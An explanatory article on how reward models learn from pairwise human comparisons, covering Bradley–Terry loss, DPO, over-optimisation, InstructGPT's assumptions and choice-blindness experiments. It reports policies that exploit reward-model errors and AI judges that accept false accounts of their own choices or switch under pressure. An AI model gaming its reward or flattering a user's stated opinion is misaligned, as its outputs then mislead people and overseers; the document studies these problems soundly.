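# Assumptions built into reward models trained on pairwise human feedback

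## How a reward model learns from pairwise comparisons

A reward model is a machine-learning model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a score for how good the answer is. Developers use reward models in post-training, the stage after a language model has learned to predict text, when they train it further to be useful and well behaved. Annotators, usually contractors, compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the reward model learns to score the picked answers higher. The developers then train the language model to write answers that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Researchers call the language model being trained the policy, a general term for a rule that maps situations to actions, which here are prompts and answers.

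### Why people compare answers

Reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and learns from rewards, is easiest when someone can write down a rule for the reward, such as points in a video game. Most of what people want has no such rule. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and game-playing agents on people's choices between short clips. They gave the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. Its designer would have to define success as a function of the robot's sensors, and a simple approximation often produces a robot that satisfies the approximation without doing what people want. People can recognise a scrambled egg even if they can't write that function.

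Written rules for scoring text have the same problem. ROUGE is a formula that scores a summary by the wording it shares with a summary a person wrote. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) compared ROUGE with annotators' choices between summaries. ROUGE agreed with the annotators about 57% of the time on summaries from models trained only to imitate human examples. On the better summaries from a model trained on human feedback, agreement fell to about 50%, no better than chance.

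Choosing the better of two answers doesn't require people to share a scale, whereas with marks out of ten, one person's seven may be another's five. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports that people in early experiments struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, and that comparisons were almost as useful as scores in tests on synthetic tasks. However, a comparison doesn't record how much better the chosen answer was, why it was chosen, or whether both answers were excellent or poor.

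### From one choice to the training loss

Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI collected tens of thousands of comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. When an annotator reads a post with two summaries and picks one, the resulting training example has three parts: the post, the chosen summary and the rejected summary. The loss, which training tries to minimize, uses no other information about the comparison, so it doesn't depend on who made the choice or how close the choice was.

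The reward model is usually built from a language model. Lambert's *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of an online book on RLHF, describes how developers add a small layer that turns the model's internal representation at the end of the text into a single number, the score. The model scores the post with the first summary, then scores the post with the second.

Those two numbers have to predict the annotator's choice, and the prediction has to be a probability, because people disagree: the researchers on the summarisation project agreed with one another on only 73% of the pairs they judged. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model. Writing $r(A)$ for the score of answer A,

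$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any difference in scores to a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5, and a large lead gives a probability close to 1.

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry set out the formula in 1952 as a method for analysing paired comparisons. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo on ranking chess players. Bradley's later overview, *Paired Comparisons*, named food technology, marketing research and sport as the fields that used such methods most. Elo ratings in chess follow the same logic, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the chance that one beats the other. In a reward model, the players are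 answers and the annotator's choice is the result of the game.

The loss for one comparison is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model had given to the choice the annotator actually made:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen})-r(\text{rejected})\big).$$

Take three summaries of the beach post, A, B and C, with invented scores of 1, 0 and −1.

| Pair | Score difference | Chance that the annotator picks the first | Loss if the annotator does | Loss if the annotator picks the second |
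|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| B against C | 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| A against C | 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |

After each batch of comparisons, training adjusts the reward model's weights slightly to reduce the loss. The less likely the model thought an annotator's choice was, the more strongly that choice pushes on the gap between the two answers' scores. Suppose the model scores answer A one point above answer B, which means it gives A a 73% chance of being picked. If the annotator picks A, the gap is pushed wider with strength 0.27, the probability the model gave to B, and if the annotator picks B, the gap is pushed narrower with strength 0.73. If annotators do pick A 73% of the time, these pushes cancel on average and the gap stays at 1. The gap therefore comes to reflect how often annotators prefer A to B.

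Adding 5 to every score, so that A, B and C have 6, 5 and 4, leaves every difference unchanged, and so every probability and every loss. The comparisons therefore cannot fix the zero point. Since annotators compare answers to the same prompt, the scores for each prompt could even be shifted by a different constant and fit the data equally well. Only differences within a prompt have meaning, so a score of 6 for a summary and 2 for a piece of travel advice do not show that the summary is better. Teams set the zero by convention. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries averaged 0.

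*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of conditions under which people's choices would follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. Each answer has a single fixed true score. Each annotator sees that score plus a personal bias and picks whichever answer then looks higher. The differences between those biases are independent draws from a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped. These conditions treat all differences between annotators as noise. Fang and colleagues also point out that no set of scores can reproduce a cycle in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

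A second difficulty, which Sun and colleagues point out, is that reward modelling has very few comparisons per answer. When researchers used the formula to rank 130 chatbots, they had more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. In reward modelling, an answer typically appears in only one comparison, which is not enough to estimate its score directly. The network has to infer the score from the answer's resemblance to other answers, and it has to do the same for answers no annotator has seen, which are the ones the policy will write.

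### Training the policy to raise the score

Once the reward model is trained, developers freeze it and use it to train the policy. The policy writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores the complete answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, most often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more likely. In the summarisation work, the policy received a score only for the complete summary, and the episode ended when the summary did.

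The policy does not chase the raw score. Stiennon and colleagues, like Ziegler and colleagues before them, subtracted a penalty for drifting from the starting point:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $\pi(y\mid x)$ the probability that the policy now writes that answer, and $\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)$ the probability before this stage of training. The penalty for an answer that has become ten times as likely is about $2.3\beta$. The average of $\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)}$ over everything the policy writes is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another, and $\beta$ sets how heavily it is penalized.

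Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores can be trusted to some extent. Ziegler and colleagues also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, while their annotators judged only the style of a continuation, such as how positive it sounded.

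*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses a simple formula for the best policy under this objective. The formula multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If the starting policy wrote A, B and C equally often and β is 1, the best policy writes them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. Halving β, which weakens the penalty for drifting from the starting policy, raises A to 87%. Adding 5 to every score still changes nothing, because the rescaling removes it.

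Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, runs that relation backwards. If scores determine the best policy, then a policy implies scores: the score of an answer is β times the logarithm of how much likelier the answer has become, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences within a prompt, so the unknown constant cancels. Rafailov and colleagues could therefore put the policy's own probabilities where the scores used to stand in the loss:

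$$\text{loss}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(\text{chosen})}{\pi_{\text{start}}(\text{chosen})} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(\text{rejected})}{\pi_{\text{start}}(\text{rejected})}\right).$$

In the example, the gap between the original scores can be recovered from the policy's probabilities. A's probability rose from 33% to 67%, a log ratio of 0.69, and B's fell from 33% to 24%, a log ratio of −0.31. The difference between the log ratios is 1, the same as the gap between the original scores. DPO is much simpler to run because it needs no separate reward model and the policy doesn't have to write new answers during training. But it uses the same formula, so it makes the same assumptions about the people who chose.

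### Over-optimisation

A reward model is an estimate of human preferences, and training a policy against it favours answers that it scores highly. Some of those answers are good, while others score well only because of errors in the reward model. If training goes on too long, the score keeps rising while true quality falls, which is called over-optimisation. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies on one early reward model, each with a weaker penalty for drifting from the starting policy, and asked annotators to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light training improved the summaries, but people liked them less and less with further training, until the reward model's predictions ran opposite to the annotators' preferences.

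Measuring such a curve takes a huge number of human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, and treated its score as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, then optimised policies against the small models while tracking the gold score. They optimised in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, which involves no training. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the one the small model scores highest is kept.

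The gold score first rose and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold score followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \ \text{ for best-of-}n, \qquad R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d) \ \text{ for reinforcement learning},$$

where α and β are constants fitted to the data (this β has nothing to do with the price of drift). The first curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance the entire gain has gone. Gao and colleagues settled on it from data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it at n = 60,000, where it still held.

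"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" examines why the gold score eventually falls as a policy is optimised against the small reward model. If the small model's score were the gold score plus well-behaved random noise, optimisation would partly select for lucky noise. The gold score would then rise less than the small model's score, but it would never fall. The paper therefore attributes most of the fall to extrapolation. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model would learn that longer is better, and the policy would keep lengthening its answers past the point where that is true.

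The fall was milder with more comparisons and larger reward models. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models barely beat chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion. Somewhat surprisingly, the drift penalty did not improve the curve. It stopped the policy earlier on the same curve, much as ending training early would have done, although Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their settings. One remedy is to collect fresh comparisons on the policy's newer answers as training proceeds. When Ziegler and colleagues tried this on Reddit summaries, annotators preferred the resulting policy 71% of the time over one whose reward model was trained only on the original model's output.

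Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that the same formula fits policies trained with DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. But not every imperfect score makes the true score rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a score that equals the true score plus a constant. Every value is wrong, but this does no harm because the score still ranks all answers correctly. The damage depends on whether the errors favour the kind of answer that optimisation makes more likely.

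Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the amount of data shifts the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) supplied one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They treat the true scores of possible answers as draws from a normal distribution. A set of M comparisons can include at most 2M answers, and the best of that many draws exceeds the average by an amount that grows only as the square root of the logarithm of M. No policy can gain more than this from the data, however it is trained. The drift allowance K, measured as a KL divergence, sets a second limit proportional to the square root of K, and the lower of the two limits applies. The sensible allowance therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A smaller allowance wastes data, and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

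Tests of the rule used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). For the smallest reward model, the square root of log M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the best achievable gain, against 57% for a straight line in M. Plain log M did nearly as well, at 99.0%, so it is clearer that the gain grows slowly than exactly how it grows. If the gain is proportional to the square root of log M, going from a thousand comparisons to a million multiplies it by about 1.4. The pattern held when noise flipped a third of the labels.

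Both studies used a model in place of human annotators. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their curves measure the gap between the reward model and its labels, but not any gap between the labels and what people want. Whether the second gap is small depends on four assumptions in the standard method. The independence assumption is that each comparison is an independent sample of one stable preference. The short-horizon assumption is that an annotator can judge what matters about an answer as soon as it appears. The no-dynamics assumption is that an answer changes nothing in the user or the world that later answers must deal with. The single-score assumption is that one number per answer can represent all criteria and all people.

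## InstructGPT and the four assumptions in the standard recipe

InstructGPT is a version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the work in unusual detail, including the guidance written for annotators. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the paper's recipe the foundation of modern RLHF. The recipe has three steps. OpenAI first trained GPT-3 to imitate answers that people had written to about 13,000 prompts. It then trained a reward model with 6 billion parameters on people's rankings of answers to about 33,000 prompts. Finally, it trained the model from the first step, called the policy, against the reward model on about 31,000 more prompts.

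### The annotators and their rankings

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. It screened them partly by how often their rankings and their flags on sensitive text matched the researchers' own, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement. Of the 19 contractors who answered a demographic survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and three quarters were under 35.

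Most prompts came from customers who had tried earlier models on OpenAI's website. For each prompt, an annotator saw between four and nine answers, gave each a mark from 1 to 7, and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it contained made-up facts. The annotator then ranked all the answers, with ties allowed. The researchers turned each ranking into pairs of a higher-ranked and a lower-ranked answer, so six answers with no ties gave 15 pairs. They dropped tied pairs. They trained the reward model on the remaining pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss, which did not use the marks or the yes-or-no answers.

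Annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group from the same vendors, who had not been screened and had produced no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. To test the reward model on new people, the team split the annotators into five groups, trained the model on four and used it to predict the choices of the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6%, compared with 72.4% for annotators whose choices were in the training data. So the reward model generalized beyond the preferences of the individuals it was trained on, at least within this kind of workforce.

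It is hard to tell whether the InstructGPT reward model's 72.4% accuracy is good, because the best possible accuracy depends on how annotators' disagreement is spread across pairs. Annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If every pair were equally contested, that rate would mean that about 84% of annotators favoured the more popular answer (0.836² + 0.164² ≈ 0.726), and a perfect reward model would predict about 84% of choices. If annotators were instead unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, no model could exceed 72.6% accuracy, and the InstructGPT reward model would be almost perfect. Collecting several judgments of each pair would settle the question, but for cost reasons most comparisons came from a single annotator.

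### Pairs from one ranking are not independent

The independence assumption has two parts. The first is that one fixed function $r$ sets the odds of every choice, whoever the annotator is and whenever they choose. The second is that, given those odds, each choice is a separate toss of a weighted coin. The probability of a whole dataset is then a product over its comparisons:

$$P(\text{all choices}) = \prod_i \sigma\big(r(x_i, \text{chosen}_i) - r(x_i, \text{rejected}_i)\big).$$

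The sum of the losses over separate comparisons is the negative logarithm of this product, so the standard loss has the assumption built in.

Ouyang and colleagues found early on that the reward model overfitted in a single pass when they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset. It fitted the training comparisons at the expense of its predictions on new ones. If a prompt has six answers, each answer appears in five pairs. Shuffling scatters those pairs across the training run, so the same text changes the model's weights five times. Shuffling therefore had much the same effect as several passes over the data, which also made the model overfit quickly.

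Their fix was to treat all the pairs from one prompt as a single batch element. The reward model scores each of the six answers once, the loss averages over the 15 pairs, and the prompt contributes to only one update. Performance on held-out comparisons improved a lot, and training took less compute. Lambert points out that the averaging also keeps prompts with long rankings from dominating. Without it, a prompt with nine answers (36 pairs) would carry six times the weight of a prompt with four answers (6 pairs).

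Six answers can be ranked in 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 720 orders. If all the orders are equally likely, a ranking carries log₂ 720 ≈ 9.5 bits of information, where one bit is the information in a fair yes-or-no question. Fifteen independent choices could carry up to 15 bits. A ranking carries less because some of its pairwise choices follow from others. For example, an annotator who puts A above B and B above C has already ranked A above C.

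The annotator's errors also tend to go together. Someone who misreads the prompt will misjudge several answers at once. Survey statisticians have a standard correction for clustered observations like these. If any two of $n$ observations have correlation $\rho$, together they are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, which is an invented figure, 15 pairs are worth 15 / (1 + 14 × 0.3) = 15 / 5.2, or about 3.

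| Answers ranked | Pairs | Possible orders | Most information in the ranking | Worth in independent pairs, if the correlation is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 24 | 4.6 bits | 2.4 |
| 6 | 15 | 720 | 9.5 bits | 2.9 |
| 9 | 36 | 362,880 | 18.5 bits | 3.1 |

At a correlation of 0.3, even a ranking of unlimited length would hold only as much information as 1 / 0.3 ≈ 3.3 independent pairs. If all 33,207 training prompts had come with six ranked answers, the dataset would have held about 498,000 pairs, but only as much information as about 96,000 independent ones. The formula is crude because it assumes the same correlation between every two pairs in a ranking, and pairs that share an answer are probably more closely correlated than pairs that don't.

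Multiplying the pairs' probabilities also gives some probability to cycles, which can't occur when an annotator sorts the answers from best to worst. If answers A, B and C have scores of 1, 0 and −1, the product gives a 6.4% chance to the cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and another 6.4% to the reverse cycle. The Plackett–Luce model, an extension of Bradley–Terry to whole rankings, avoids this by treating a ranking as a series of picks. The first pick is the best of all the answers and the next is the best of those left, with each answer's chance proportional to $e^{r}$. The order A, B, C then has probability 0.67 × 0.73 ≈ 0.49, and the probabilities of the six orders add up to 1. Lambert reports that the early open models Starling 7B and 34B used a loss of this kind.

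Statisticians had studied the problems with splitting rankings into pairs before language models made the practice common. *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (2016) considers partial rankings, which leave the order of some items open. If an analyst extracts every available pair, weights them equally and treats them as independent, the estimated scores can stay wrong even with unlimited data. InstructGPT's rankings were partial wherever an annotator declared a tie, so this problem may affect them. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) uses only pairs with no item in common, which are independent under Plackett–Luce. Six answers yield three such pairs, so this method discards twelve of the fifteen possible pairs.

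More answers per prompt do help, but only with part of the error. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, analysed data in which each of $N_x$ prompts has several scored answers, $N$ in total. For a method that learns the differences between scores, and a finite set of candidate reward functions, their bound on the error has roughly the form

$$\frac{F^2}{N_x} + \frac{\sigma^2 + F R_{\max}}{N},$$

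where $F$ caps the candidates' scores, $R_{\max}$ caps the observed rewards and $\sigma^2$ is the noise in them. Ranking more answers per prompt shrinks the second term and leaves the first untouched. Only new prompts shrink the first. Their data are numerical scores rather than choices, so the result carries over to InstructGPT by analogy.

Grouping pairs by prompt also doesn't account for correlation between prompts. If 40 people shared the ranking work equally, each ranked answers to about 830 prompts, and someone who likes bullet points probably likes them in most of those. With one annotator per comparison, it is difficult to separate that person's habits from a preference that most people share. Researchers have also tested whether the same person would choose the same way twice, by swapping or repeating annotators' choices.

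### The episode ends after one answer

In the last step of the recipe, as in the earlier summarisation work, an episode consists of one randomly chosen prompt, one answer and one score. Training ran for 256,000 episodes, about eight per prompt. Ouyang and colleagues call this a bandit environment, after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit", which pays out at once and on which one pull has no effect on the next. It is a contextual bandit if the learner is given a situation before acting, as the policy is given a prompt.

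Reinforcement learning in general deals with longer problems. Lambert gives the example of a thermostat: switching the heater on warms the room, and the next decision has to start from the new temperature. In the usual notation the learner maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\right], \qquad s_{t+1}\sim p(\,\cdot \mid s_t,a_t),$$

where $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ the action, $p$ the rule by which one situation leads to the next, and $\gamma$ a factor that discounts later rewards. In standard RLHF there is one step, the action is the entire answer $y$, and the objective, apart from the penalty for drift, is the average of $r(x,y)$.

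Getting from the first objective to the second takes two assumptions. The short-horizon assumption is that $r(x,y)$, learned from people who have just read the answer, captures the answer's full eventual value. The no-dynamics assumption is that the next prompt has the same distribution whatever the policy wrote, so that $P(x_{\text{next}} \mid x, y) = P(x_{\text{next}})$. Either can fail without the other. The short-horizon assumption fails if a mistake in tax advice surfaces a year later, long after the user has left the conversation. The no-dynamics assumption fails if a curt reply makes a user give up, because training includes no such user, even though an annotator can see immediately that the reply is curt.

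About 8% of the prompts in InstructGPT's reward-model data were chat conversations, but the earlier turns were a fixed part of the prompt. The policy wrote only the next reply, so its replies never affected later turns that it had to answer.

Early in the InstructGPT project, annotators marked whether an answer was potentially harmful. The team dropped this question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text. They replaced it with questions that annotators could answer from the text alone, such as whether the answer denigrated a protected class or contained violent content. This probably made the labels more reliable, but the labels measured something narrower than harm.

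*Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) formulates RLHF without the two assumptions. The situation is the whole conversation so far, the user's next message depends on that conversation and the policy's reply, and the reward may depend on the next message too. Longer episodes alone don't fix an inaccurate reward model, though. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a policy exchanged up to four replies with a language model that played a patient. The reward model's score kept rising while performance on a separate benchmark, MindEval, first improved and then fell, much as it had in single-turn training. The policy had again learned habits that the reward model overrated, such as asking several questions in one reply.

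### One ranking for several criteria

The single-score assumption is that some function $r(x,y)$ gives each answer one number, and that these numbers order answers correctly for every criterion that matters and every person whose preferences count. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) questions even a weaker version. If choices between pairs are the only evidence of people's rewards, it is unclear that any true numerical reward exists beyond the order those choices imply.

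InstructGPT's annotators judged answers on whether they were helpful, truthful and harmless. These criteria can conflict, most obviously when a user asks for something dangerous. While labelling training data, annotators ranked helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, they had instructions to give truthfulness and harmlessness more weight for most tasks. They could still prefer a more helpful answer, but only if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and outside high-stakes areas such as medical or legal advice.

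The same annotator could therefore rank the same two answers one way for training and the other way for evaluation. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged this. They said they really cared about the evaluation priorities, but that training on them would have meant teaching the model to refuse some requests. The risk varies by application, and a model that learned to refuse might also refuse innocent instructions. They left the problem for later work.

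In most cases, InstructGPT followed instructions even where this could cause harm. When a prompt explicitly asked for toxic text, its output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. But truthfulness improved, even though annotators ranked it below helpfulness during training. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Presumably the annotators still didn't find false answers very helpful.

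A reward model that gives a single score can also apply one criterion where it doesn't belong. InstructGPT tended to hedge, and when asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there were too many factors to predict the outcome. Ouyang and colleagues suspected this was partly because they had told labelers to reward humility about uncertain matters, and the reward model had learned to score hedged answers higher in general.

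The single score also has to represent many people's preferences. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that InstructGPT reflected the preferences of their annotators, of the researchers who wrote the instructions and, through the choice of prompts, of OpenAI's customers. They doubted that the average annotator's preference was always the right target, for instance when a text affects a minority group more than others. According to *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025), choices between two answers cannot reveal correlations in how people value different answers, such as whether those who like one blunt answer tend to like another, but choices of the best of three can. Although InstructGPT's annotators ranked at least four answers at a time, the Bradley–Terry loss does not model these correlations.

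### Where the premises came from

*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces these premises to fields that had little to do with language. The idea that a single quantity can express what people want comes from philosophy and economics. The *Port-Royal Logic*, a French textbook of 1662, advised weighing goods and evils by their probability. Jeremy Bentham proposed that everything in life could be weighed this way, and in 1931 Frank Ramsey made the idea quantitative. In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy a few axioms acts as if maximising the expected value of one utility function.

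The optimiser came from control theory. In the 1950s Richard Bellman developed methods for finding the best sequence of actions in a system with known rules and a fixed quantity to minimise, such as the energy a machine uses. Reinforcement learning grew out of these methods and took the word "reward" from the psychology of animal learning. Its guarantees hold when the environment is stable and the same action in the same situation always earns the same reward.

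Lambert and colleagues argue that RLHF combined the two traditions without checking whether either's premises still held. People's preferences drift, even while they label one example after another, but RLHF treats those labels as independent. Economists disagree about whether preferences can be measured or added up across people, and Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule can combine individual rankings while meeting a short list of fairness conditions. Training one reward model on pooled comparisons also combines people's preferences. The problem with horizon and dynamics comes mainly from RLHF, which kept control theory's optimiser but removed the later steps that control theory's methods were designed to handle.

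Lambert goes further in a 2026 lecture, *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*. It lists von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and concludes that essentially none of them hold in RLHF. One axiom is transitivity, which rules out cycles. InstructGPT's rankings satisfied it automatically, so the data couldn't have shown whether the annotators' preferences did. (The theorem's "independence" axiom concerns choices between gambles and is unrelated to the statistical independence of comparisons.)

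The historical argument explains why nobody had to defend these premises when RLHF began, but it doesn't show how much damage they do. Lambert and colleagues mainly offer questions for developers to investigate rather than measurements. If an axiom fails, no utility function represents people's preferences exactly, but a reward model can still predict most of their choices. Lambert himself calls the Bradley–Terry formula a useful approximation that often works well.

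### What the simplifications made possible

The best argument for the standard recipe is how well it worked. Annotators preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had examples in its prompt. They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full-size GPT-3. Contractors who had produced no training data favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate. Imitation training and reinforcement learning for the largest model also took little compute, about 65 petaflop/s-days (a unit of computing work), which is less than 2% of the 3,640 that GPT-3 needed.

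Each assumption saved money or effort. With one annotator per comparison, the budget covered more prompts, which Lee and colleagues' bound suggests is often the better use of it. In their analysis, comparing answers to the same prompt also helps because learning from differences cancels any tendency for some prompts to attract higher marks whatever the answer. Ending the episode after one answer avoided having to build a simulated user or wait to see what happened to a real one. A single score gives the reinforcement-learning algorithm an unambiguous target.

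The assumptions also fitted much of the work. Nearly half of the prompts asked for writing such as a story or an advertisement, and many others were questions, requests for ideas, or requests to rewrite or summarise text. A reader can judge most short stories on the spot, and the story doesn't affect the next customer's request. Lambert notes that recipes now have many more stages, some of which train models in environments that respond to their actions, but the standard setup still covers one prompt and one answer.

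Treating each answer as a separate problem can make sense even when a task has several turns. *COBALT* (2026) studies models that write a program, see the results of some tests and try again. It relies on an earlier argument that this task is "one-step recoverable", meaning that a bad program doesn't stop the model from writing a good one next. In its formulation, a poor attempt therefore loses only the gap between its reward and the best reward available at that turn. Choosing the best program at each turn is then the best long-run plan, and the problem reduces to a contextual bandit. The argument depends on mistakes being easy to undo, which is reasonable for a program in a test environment but less so for advice that a user has already acted on.

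## Experiments that swap or repeat annotators' choices

The Bradley–Terry formula treats people's inconsistent choices as random draws from fixed odds, so it can't represent preferences that change with the day, the wording of the question or the layout of the screen. Researchers have looked for such changes by telling people they made a choice they didn't make and seeing whether they object, and by asking the same question again later.

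### Choice blindness

In 2005 the psychologist Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between photographs of faces, secretly swapped the chosen photograph for the other one, and asked them to explain their choice. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many gave confident, detailed reasons for a choice they had not made. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tried the same trick on people comparing AI answers. Fifty paid participants recruited through Prolific each judged 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. For ten of the pairs, a second page then showed a single answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a written justification. On four of those ten, it was the answer the participant had rejected.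 The page had no A or B label, and the other answer was no longer visible.

Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unnoticed, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four of their swaps. One participant had chosen an answer that traced Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. When the second page showed the rejected answer instead, which states that Lucifer is a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

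The written reasons make the 91% less striking. In 69 of the 200 cases (34.5%), the justification referred to something in the answer the person had originally chosen, even though they did not report a swap. Another 71 were too vague to trace to either answer ("Good response. I like it"). Only 42 (21%) clearly drew on the substituted text. Nine people objected to none of their swaps but described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards.

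The swap also came after the choice, when an ordinary annotation platform would already have stored the label the annotator intended. So the experiment shows that most of these people did not hold their choice firmly enough to protest when a web page reversed it. It doesn't show that 91% of labels are wrong, or that these people would have chosen differently if asked again, which Wu leaves to future work. Professional platforms often keep both answers on screen, which would probably make a swap easier to spot. Earlier experiments with faces, however, found that a swapped choice carried over into later choices, so a false record can change what people prefer.

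### Fifteen AI judges

Developers often use language models instead of people to compare answers. Wu tested fifteen 2024 and 2025 models from eight providers. For each of 200 pairs, the model picked the better answer and gave its reasons. Wu then calmly told the model it had chosen the other answer and asked it to elaborate. Nine models almost always corrected the mistake, accepting the false claim at most 1.5% of the time. The other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases.

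This test is easier than the human one because the model's first reply stays in the conversation, where the model can look back at it. When that reply contained only a label and no reasons, four models accepted the false choice significantly more often, and DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models did almost perfectly either way, so shallow matching against a model's own earlier text explains some of the models' results but not all.

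In another condition, the experimenter reported the model's choice correctly but called the other answer much better and suggested that the model reconsider. The median model switched its choice 91.4% of the time. Changing one's mind on a close call can be reasonable, but if a judge's label simply follows the last opinion it heard, the label adds no information to that opinion.

### Training on swapped labels

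To see how much wrong labels matter, Wu trained two reward models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on the 160,800 training comparisons in HH-RLHF after swapping the chosen and rejected answers in a random share of them. On 8,552 held-out comparisons, Wu measured accuracy, which is how often the reward model gave the human-chosen answer the higher score, and the margin, which is the average difference between the two scores. The smaller model's margin halved when 16.3% of labels were wrong, and the larger model's halved at 32.6%. Accuracy changed much less, with the smaller model losing 0.9 percentage points when 10% of labels were swapped.

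The reason is in the arithmetic of a swap. Suppose people prefer A to B with probability $p$, and a fraction $s$ of the labels is then reversed at random. The share of labels that favour A becomes

$$p' = (1-s)\,p + s\,(1-p) = \tfrac12 + (1-2s)\left(p-\tfrac12\right).$$

As long as $s$ is below a half, random swaps move every preference closer to 50% without reversing it, so $p'$ stays on the same side of 50% as $p$. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, so a perfectly trained reward model with unlimited data would lose no accuracy until half the labels were swapped. The gap between the scores, however, would shrink as soon as any labels were swapped. The table shows the gap for a pair whose true gap is 1, next to the accuracy that the smaller model actually lost.

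| Labels swapped | Share of labels favouring A | Gap an ideal reward model would learn | Accuracy lost by the smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73% | 1.00 | none |
| 10% | 68% | 0.78 | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 64% | 0.57 | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 59% | 0.37 | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 17.4 points |

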